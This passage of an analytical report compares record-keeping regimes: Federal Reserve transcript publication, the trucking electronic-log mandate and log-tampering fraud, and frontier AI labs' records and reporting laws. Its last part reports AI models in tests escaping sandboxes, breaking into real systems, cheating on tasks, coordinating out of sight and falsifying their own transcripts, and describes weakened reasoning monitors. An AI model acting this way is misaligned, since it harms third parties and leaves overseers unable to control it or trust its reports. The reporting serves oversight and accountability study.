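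Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that members officially dissented only 7.5 percent of the time but voiced disagreement about 30 percent of the time when they discussed the short-term interest rate, so votes alone reveal little about these discussions. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that the prospect of publication made members less willing to disagree. Between 1989 and 1997, Greenspan presented a proposal first and the others responded. After 1993 they were less likely to object aloud, even after Meade and Stasavage controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts, according to their account in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008). In a column for VoxEU, they added that prepared statements had increasingly replaced offhand remarks and interruptions.

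This compares averages before and after one date, and other things changed around the same time. The economy was in a different part of the business cycle, and the Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions.

### New and experienced members

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing members with each other. A newcomer has more of a reputation to build than someone who has spent decades at the Fed, so publication should affect the newcomer more. Changes in the economy or in the editing should affect both. Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members who were serving in late 1993, over a window of four years on each side, with this regression:

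y = member's usual level + level at that meeting + η × experience + φ × experience × after

Here y is a feature of a member's speech, experience is years at the Fed, and "after" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. If φ is negative, less experienced members increased y more than their colleagues once they knew about publication. For the count of numbers a member cited when discussing the economy, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. This difference is about half the average of 8.32 before the change, or 48.1 percent before rounding.

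They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members gave their views of the economy after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion, members reacted to Greenspan's proposal. The table gives the estimated change for a newcomer relative to that more experienced colleague, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| Feature of a newcomer's speech | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
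| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers cited | +48.1% | +77.8% |
| Share of time on data | +24.3% | No clear change |
| Statements made | No clear change | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52.1% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −7.0% | +5.5% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not estimated | +3.5% |

Newcomers apparently prepared more, since they brought more data to the economic discussion and covered topics that their colleagues did not. Once Greenspan had made a proposal, however, they asked fewer questions, kept closer to the common agenda and became less likely to disagree. This fits Tetlock's point about audiences whose views are known, because everyone in the policy discussion had just heard what the most powerful person in the room wanted.

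The evidence for better preparation is weaker on one measure, the use of numbers in the economic discussion. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false date, October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened. The estimated effect on this measure was 47.5 percent, close to the 48.1 percent at the real date, though it was not statistically significant. They attribute it to noise. The other signs of preparation, newcomers' time on data in the economic discussion and their use of numbers in the policy discussion, both fell relative to their colleagues at the false date, though not significantly. The case for preparation is therefore reasonable, but the 48.1 percent figure probably deserves less weight than its statistical significance suggests. Members can also quote more figures to look prepared without having understood more.

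The measure of dissent is indirect. Hansen and colleagues used Meade's hand-coding of the transcripts to learn which mixtures of topics tended to go with disagreement, then estimated from each member's topics how likely that member was to agree. When they used Meade's record of spoken disagreement instead, newcomers again seemed to disagree less, but the difference between them and experienced members was not statistically significant. The drop in questions and statements is easier to interpret, because measuring it doesn't require a model of what a dissenting speech looks like.

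### Which effect was larger

More preparation should make a member's contribution more informative, while conformity should make it less so. To estimate the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how closely the topics that member raised matched what others discussed later. The measure gives more weight to matches with colleagues who are themselves influential.

After 1993, newcomers became more influential relative to experienced members. Their influence on the committee's discussion at the next meeting rose by 0.8 to 5.5 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan by 1.6 to 12.4 percent. Within the same meeting, their influence on the committee rose by 1.8 to 6.7 percent, but most estimates for Greenspan were too uncertain to show an effect. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was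 at least as important as the loss from conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

Part of the rise in newcomers' influence may come from conformity. The measure across meetings compares a newcomer's topics in one policy discussion with everyone's topics in the next. If the committee's agenda changes slowly, a newcomer who sticks to it will appear influential without having persuaded anyone, because the next discussion will cover similar topics. The measure within a meeting is less affected because it starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues. Those results also support preparation as an explanation, but they are modest and provide little evidence about Greenspan. A net benefit is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people changed how they spoke.

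### Disagreement outside the meeting

Members who voiced less disagreement in meetings could have kept their doubts to themselves or raised them elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting instead of voting against each other. Governors cast about 55 percent of dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 (204 of 373), but only about 5 percent from 1994 to 2013 (4 of 76). Regional bank presidents cast the rest.

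Governors could easily talk to the chair outside meetings, because they worked in the same buildings. Hansen and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, who joined the board in 1996, on how Greenspan, then the chair, visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A federal open-government law, which the Fed broadly follows, discouraged the whole committee from meeting privately beforehand but allowed conversations between two people.

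The timing of the fall in dissents fits displacement, but publication of the transcripts was not the only change. In February 1994 the Fed also began announcing its decisions in a public statement after meetings, which may have made it more important to look united. Greenspan's growing authority could also have reduced dissents. It is also unclear whether private visits became more common after 1993, since nobody kept a record of them. Members don't seem to have moved their arguments to the phone, since telephone conferences that discussed monetary policy fell from 16 in the four years before November 1993 to 5 in the four years after.

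The presidents of the regional banks had fewer chances than the governors to settle things in private. When Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, their main results became stronger, so private conversations with Greenspan are unlikely to explain why newcomers prepared more and questioned less. The record seems to have changed what the presidents said in meetings, and it may also have led the governors to move some of their discussion into private.

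### Publishing only part of the discussion

The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefit of preparation without losing candour. Its rate-setting committee met over two days. Members debated freely on the first and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015, after a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues think this makes sense because members have done their thinking by the second day, so publicity can do little harm to spontaneous debate, while the prospect of publication still encourages them to build a careful argument.

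The arrangement works if its purpose is to make people prepare. It is less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether anyone raised a warning, because a member could voice a doubt on the first day and leave it out of the script. US audit files partly avoid this problem because they must include disagreements, but a team can still decide what counts as one.

How much the Fed should disclose is again in dispute. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Warsh, who became chair in 2026, quickly cut back the Fed's public communications, shortening the statement after each meeting and removing hints about future interest rates. In October, Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, called for the Fed to publish transcripts sooner to increase accountability (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). If reputation drives the changes after 1993,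 a shorter delay would probably strengthen both changes, since more members would still have careers to protect when their words came out.

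## Truck drivers' electronic logs

In December 2017 the United States made most truck drivers replace their paper logbooks with electronic devices that are much harder to falsify. The devices record working hours, but the government's aim was to reduce crashes. Because officials count crashes and speeding offences separately from the logs, researchers can test whether the devices made driving safer. This is a more direct test than the Fed transcripts offered, since researchers could see that publishing them changed how members spoke, but not whether interest-rate decisions got better.

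### From paper to the engine

US hours-of-service rules allow a truck driver to drive for up to 11 hours within a working day of up to 14, and also set weekly limits. The rules are meant to keep tired drivers off the road, but estimates of how many crashes involve fatigue vary widely. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites up to 20 percent for buses and large trucks. Land Line's *A year later, a preliminary study says the ELD mandate hasn’t improved* (2019) gives a range from 1.4 to just under 4 percent. Land Line is the magazine of an owner-operators' association that opposed electronic logging devices (ELDs).

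Drivers filled in the paper logs themselves, and false entries were easy to make and common, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). It cites a 1992 survey of 1,249 long-haul drivers in which about three quarters admitted regularly breaking the hours rules. Nineteen percent said they had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous month.

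An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records driving time automatically when the truck moves. A driver or employer can correct an entry and add a note explaining why, but the device has to keep the original, much as India's accounting software does. The driver still enters other work by hand, including time spent waiting at a warehouse. Drivers can therefore record waiting as rest to save their weekly hours for driving, and the devices have not stopped this, according to the National Academies.

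The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) enforced it lightly at first, then strictly from 1 April 2018, with heavier penalties for driving without a device. The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

An earlier federal study, reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, gave some support for this optimism. Trucks with electronic logs had an 11.7 percent lower crash rate. But the study covered only 11 companies, mostly larger ones, and compared trucks that already had the devices with trucks that didn't. The rate of preventable crashes was only 5.1 percent lower. Better rest should mainly reduce preventable crashes, so part of the larger figure probably came from other differences between the trucks.

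### What changed at small companies

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, found a better comparison. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed electronic logs years before the mandate, so it hardly affected them, while most small companies had waited. Any bad weather or heavier traffic in 2018 should have increased crashes in both groups. The researchers therefore measured how much more the small companies changed than the large ones, a method called difference-in-differences.

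The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* describes a study that used about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight large companies served as the comparison group.

Drivers broke the hours rules less often, as the government had intended. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, gives the researchers' early results for owner-operators, who run their own trucks. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 10.6 percent of inspections. The share fell to 8.0 percent under light enforcement and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. The published study estimates that companies with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the mandate.

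Unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, became more common. The early results come from comparing weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Owner-operators | Companies with 2 to 6 trucks | Large companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes | +11.6% | Similar rise | Slight fall, statistically insignificant |

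Unsafe-driving violations by owner-operators rose from 248 a week to 356. If they had grown only as fast as violations at large companies, the number would have been about 264, so the actual number was roughly 35 percent higher. In the published study, the increase for single-truck companies is 26 percent, and crashes at small companies did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen.

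### A fixed clock and pay by the mile

Most long-distance drivers earn money by the mile or by the load and get little or nothing for waiting. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles by driving for 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours. With an accurate log, the driver has to stop after 11 hours and 660 miles, and loses the pay for the other 60 miles. The driver can recover all of that pay by driving at about 65.5 miles an hour.

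Delays add to the pressure, because the 14-hour day keeps running while the truck stands at a loading dock. If loading takes five hours, only nine remain for driving. With a paper log, the driver could have recorded a later start to the day. With an electronic log, the easiest way to make up the time is to hurry, which does not appear as a violation in the hours log. This displacement to another method resembles the cuts to research that managers may have made when changing accounting estimates became riskier.

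Together, the fall in hours violations and the rise in speeding suggest that many drivers really did cut their hours. Inspectors find most hours violations by reading the log, so the fall alone could just mean that drivers had found better ways to cheat. But drivers who were still working as long as before would have had no new reason to speed.

Other evidence on pay fits this explanation. The National Academies cite a survey in which drivers paid by the hour were about 10 percent less likely to have had a crash than drivers paid by the mile. Hourly jobs tend to have shorter, more regular routes, though, so pay may not be the cause.

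Hours violations among owner-operators levelled off at around 5 to 6 percent of inspections, which the researchers attribute to the low chance of an inspection. In the deterrence model, the device raises the share of violations that the log records, but someone still has to read it. The improvement seems to have lasted. The National Academies report that, on the FMCSA's own measure, the share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.17 percent before the mandate to 0.77 percent between December 2018 and December 2021.

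### How much the crash figures can show

The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on hours and speeding. According to Land Line, an early draft of the study, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019), estimated that the mandate led to between 2,290 and 3,266 additional crashes a year. The published version reports only that crashes may have increased.

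The draft's weekly crash totals for all trucks, also reported in Land Line, were 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. The increase under light enforcement was probably due in large part to winter, since that period ran from mid-December to the end of March. The government predicted 1,844 fewer crashes a year, which is about 35 a week, or 2 percent of the total before the mandate. An effect that small would be hard to detect amid the normal variation of a single year. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a benefit close to 11.7 percent, but they can't rule out a small benefit or establish that the mandate did harm.

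A small increase in crashes is at least plausible. A 2006 federal study of large-truck crashes, summarised by the National Academies, associated driver fatigue with 13 percent of them and driving too fast for the conditions with 22.9 percent. If fatigue-related crashes fell by a quarter and speed-related crashes rose by a quarter, the total would rise by about 2.5 percent, assuming the two groups don't overlap.

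The small companies' results may also have differed from the large ones' for reasons unrelated to their logs. Freight was booming in 2018, and small companies may have picked up much of the extra work. Scott and colleagues adjusted for total freight volumes, the number of registered companies and the number of inspections. These adjustments are reasonable, but they don't measure how many miles the small companies drove. The data also end five months after strict enforcement began, which gave drivers and their customers little time to adjust schedules.

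Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speed. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he reports a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry from the eight months before April 2018 to the eight months after. He thinks drivers slowed down because many companies bought their electronic logs as part of systems that also send the truck's speed to the office.

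This could be true at companies with an office that monitors drivers. Owner-operators have no such office, so speeding could fall across the industry and still rise among the drivers Scott and colleagues were most concerned with. Bryan also compares autumn and winter with spring and summer, and the "before" period includes more than three months of the mandate. These points don't fully resolve the disagreement, because the early results in MHL News show a small increase in unsafe-driving violations even at large companies. But if Bryan is right about the cause, recording speed as well as hours would take away the drivers' main way of making up time.

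No later study seems to have found the fall in crashes that the government predicted. The National Academies concluded in 2024 that the rise in speeding violations made the mandate's net safety benefit questionable. They also warned that non-randomised studies of truck crashes reveal little about causes. The government couldn't confirm that the mandate had improved safety, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

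### Devices that produce false logs

Drivers can also avoid the new limits by buying a device that doesn't enforce them. Because the government let manufacturers certify their own products and trucking companies choose which one to buy, a manufacturer can attract customers by making a device that is easy to cheat.

*FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the FMCSA's allegations that several providers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) helped trucking companies falsify logs. Companies could allegedly call a support line to have driving time erased and replaced with rest while the truck was still on the road. Providers also allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that a driver demonstrated such a reset to the head of the FMCSA in the cab of a parked truck.

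Some of the false logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which happens when someone shortens the driving time without changing the distance. A 650-mile trip takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour, so a log that records only five hours of driving implies a speed of 130. An inspector can catch this by dividing the distance by the time, but a more careful forger would change the distance too.

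These frauds work because the provider controls the log until an inspector sees it. If the device sent a hash of its log to the regulator every few minutes, an inspector could tell if someone had later erased driving time. Some companies use fake driver accounts, called "ghost drivers", to make one person's long day look like two people's legal ones. A hash would not help against these because the entries are false from the start. A truck from a company that ran such a scheme killed three people in Virginia in December 2022, according to FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters*.

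Companies that tamper with their logs seem to be more dangerous. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents inspectors, made tampering a focus of its three-day inspection drive in May 2026 and then looked at two years of crash records. Lockridge (2026), in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, reports that companies cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than the others. The alliance presents this as an association, and a company that fakes its logs may also neglect its brakes or hire reckless drivers, so making its logs accurate might not bring its crash rate down to normal.

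### Removing devices from the list

The FMCSA can remove a device from its list of registered products. It revoked 34 devices in 2025 up to 8 December, up from 21 in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025). But manufacturers had been able to register revoked devices again, as the agency acknowledged in Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*.

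In December 2025 the agency announced that it would vet devices before listing them. Its staff now verify the manufacturer's contact details, the technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of current and revoked products. This should catch a manufacturer that submits the same device under a new name. But the agency did not introduce outside certification (Lockridge (2025), *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*). Manufacturers still certify their own devices, so the main conflict of interest remains.

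The penalty for drivers also went up. Since 1 April 2026, inspectors who find a log falsified by tampering have taken the driver off the road, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026). A driver paid by the mile immediately loses income. The penalty still depends on the inspector recognising a false log, which a provider may have altered only minutes earlier.

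The FMCSA removed 133 devices on 12 November 2026, the most it had ever removed at one time. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12. The removals may prevent less cheating than the number suggests. *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same underlying software, so a company that loses one device could buy another with the same weaknesses. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent testers to certify devices before they reach the market.

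Trucking companies have 60 days to replace the revoked devices, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). The grace period protects companies that bought a bad device in good faith, but it also lets companies that bought one to cheat keep using it until about mid-January 2027.

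## What frontier AI labs record now, and who reads it

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, keep detailed records, including transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a test. The new AI laws mostly require summaries, which the labs write themselves. In trucking, by contrast, a roadside inspector can stop a truck and read the log itself, though it is much less detailed than the labs' records.

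### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires four kinds of document from them, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Document | When | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
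| Safety framework | Reviewed every year, with any major change published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | By the release of each new model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the lab's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | The state's emergency office |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases |

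A lab can use its system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards, as the transparency report SB 53 requires. The lab may black out trade secrets and security details, but must then keep the full version for five years. The law sets no such period for test results or internal discussions that are never published.

Cal OES, the state's emergency office, says labs submit the other two documents confidentially. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish its first anonymised report on incidents in 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the main group. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, according to a California State Assembly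 analysis.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define a reportable incident the same way, and a report needs to contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

The European Union has gone further in letting a regulator ask for records. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documentation from companies that provide general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In practice, the office works through a voluntary Code of Practice, and a lab that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that the code leaves labs to define what is relevant at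 each step of development. Labs therefore decide much of what goes into the documentation the AI Office can demand.

No law seems to require a frontier lab to seal these records against later changes. SB 53 forbids labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that rewrote an old memo to support a false statement would be taking a legal risk, but the state would have no hash of the original to compare with the rewritten memo.

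### Counting refusals as successes

A system card is the closest thing to a public decision record that most labs produce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes two judgement calls that show how much a reader can learn from a system card.

The first concerns tests of whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some such questions, so a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It published both scores, along with a warning level based on human experts' performance.

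| Test | Original score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Warning level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

The choice changed the result only on the last test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. The original score corresponds to 38 correct answers and the adjusted one to 54, so OpenAI gave Astra credit for 16 questions that it did not fully answer. Astra needed to get ten of those right to reach the warning level. It would have got about four right by guessing among the four options, or about 14 if it had done as well on them as on the other 44 questions. The test can't show how much Astra knew about the questions it refused.

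OpenAI treated Astra as having "High" capability in this area, which means stronger safeguards. That decision probably didn't depend on the adjustment, because Astra scored far above the warning level in virology without it. The adjustment is also conservative, and OpenAI had used it in earlier system cards, so it probably didn't choose the method after seeing Astra's scores.

Martino Lena objects that OpenAI presented a choice about which error to prefer as if it were a technical method. The objection is partly fair, but OpenAI did call the result a conservative upper bound, and anyone who disagrees with that choice can use the original scores. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong did something like this in *GPT-6 Astra* and concluded that the few large jumps in the scores were probably due to the adjustment, whereas OpenAI had mostly attributed them to its safety training, which made the model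 refuse more often.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

The second judgement call favoured release. Models like Astra write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI uses other models to check this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially less useful for this than that of earlier models. Astra often wrote less, or left out the evidence a monitor would need. It can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute put the length of maths task it could manage this way at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 for its predecessor.

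OpenAI released Astra anyway, explaining that it regards a model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and that Astra had behaved better than its predecessor in tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misconduct.

The same system card contains evidence against relying on such tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra. At one high setting, 41.1 percent of Astra's samples included a mention that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7 percent for an older model. Apollo therefore did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, its results may not carry over to ordinary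 use, where weaker monitoring matters most. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and deserves credit for publishing the material that critics need.

OpenAI was less precise about the future. It wrote that it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not give the limit. An outsider could therefore hardly ever show that OpenAI had broken this commitment, as with a vague preregistration. The card also doesn't name the people who approved the release or record whether anyone disagreed, both of which an American audit file would have to do.

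OpenAI has also edited the card since publication. It added a dated change log that lists the removal of a comparison chart on 9 September and the correction of scores on a health test on 22 September, but the log does not give the old scores. ClinicalTrials.gov, by contrast, lets readers open earlier versions of a record.

### Three months in Anthropic's transcripts

A system card covers only what a lab has noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its stored test records contained serious incidents nobody there had noticed.

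Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In six test runs, three models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

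In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs of that test, it recognised that the target was real and carried on. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third model stopped its attack on its own when it concluded that its target was real.

The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day, reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the second day. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

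In the deterrence model's terms, a high share of conduct was recorded, but almost none was read with care. Occasional spot checks would not have helped much. Reading a random 1 percent of those runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and reading 10 percent would have had a 47 percent chance. Reviewers need software that searches every run, and a reason to use it. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have monitored the tests as they ran and read the transcripts more thoroughly.

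Once someone read the transcripts, they showed what each model had done and what it had written about its situation. Without them, Anthropic could hardly have told a careless model from one that stopped. But Anthropic began the review because a competitor had published its own failure, and no law would have forced it to do so.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble before the escape that prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Working as agents, the models found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

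In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software store. Staff took the store offline and closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

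According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after another alert, and announced it the next day.

Records existed, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI does not explain in its report why the on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June. This is speculation, but if they had been required to write down their reasons, a manager might have reread them after the outage eight days later and reached a different conclusion. Decision records are meant for decisions like this one. OpenAI has since promised clear rules on when staff must escalate such behaviour and who may stop a test. It also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security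 team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

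METR also found that the agents falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Sealing such a transcript afterwards would only preserve the false version. The agents could influence the record of their own actions, much as the auditors at Deloitte Canada controlled the clock that dated their work, so the recording software has to run somewhere the agents can't reach.

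The investigators had unusually good access to what the agents did, but not to what OpenAI's staff decided. The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work. METR said the report notes every important removal. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it chose some of the wording partly with the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in mind.

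### Below California's threshold

The attack did not trigger California's reporting law, SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the attack might meet some of the conditions for the fourth kind, but was unlikely to meet the one about catastrophic risk. They also noted that nobody outside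 yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

METR answered that question on 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing, when it reported the falsified transcripts. This finding strengthens the case for deception, though the condition about catastrophic risk remains hard to meet. It also shows a flaw in the rule, which calls for a report only after a lab or regulator knows that an incident is reportable, when they may need to investigate to learn that.

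SB 53's transparency reports would not have covered the main model either, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The same was true of one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents.

OpenAI told the EU authorities about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such an incident. GovAI wants governments to make labs report near misses and to specify which data labs must preserve. METR has urged labs to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI now wants California to toughen its AI law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI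 law it once fought*.

### Reasons to write less

A lab that writes down its doubts creates evidence that someone may later use against it. On 30 September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

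*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the FTC also planned to request information from METR. Labs could become more reluctant to let evaluators in, since a regulator may obtain whatever the evaluators write down. METR had worried about discouraging labs even before the FTC confirmed its inquiry.

However, the inquiry also gives labs a reason to keep good records. Brinsa explains that FTC policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A lab that advertises its models as tested or monitored will want dated evidence of it. Deleting files during an investigation would also be dangerous, as Google learned from its missing chats. Labs are more likely to keep the test results and discuss their doubts aloud instead of in writing.

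SB 53 creates a similar temptation. It requires labs to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty to report depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for one, a company has an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all. A California lab can't ignore these risks completely, because its published framework must explain how it assesses them, but it could still assess them more superficially.

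Staff may also write less if they fear for their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he considered communicating with METR part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

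Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. But colleagues respond to what they believe happened, and the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. New members of the Federal Reserve's committee became more guarded even though they faced no such threat to their jobs. Nobody seems to have measured whether staff at AI labs now write down fewer objections.

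### Decisions that changed after someone read the record

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July because of what it found in its transcripts. This is good evidence that a record changed a lab's decision, since neither Anthropic nor the organisations it reached had otherwise noticed the incidents. OpenAI's case is similar but less clear. An automated alert led its staff to the evidence, and by 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack.

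In both cases the record helped people respond to something that had already gone wrong. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone at a frontier lab decided more carefully because they knew the decision would be recorded. The Astra release is a weak test of this. OpenAI knew it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, and it disclosed the decline in monitoring and released the model anyway. The duty to publish may have led OpenAI to explain itself better or to add safeguards, such as the wider monitoring it introduced with the release, but the attack on Hugging Face had also given it a strong reason to add safeguards.

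### Stage reviews and evaluators inside labs

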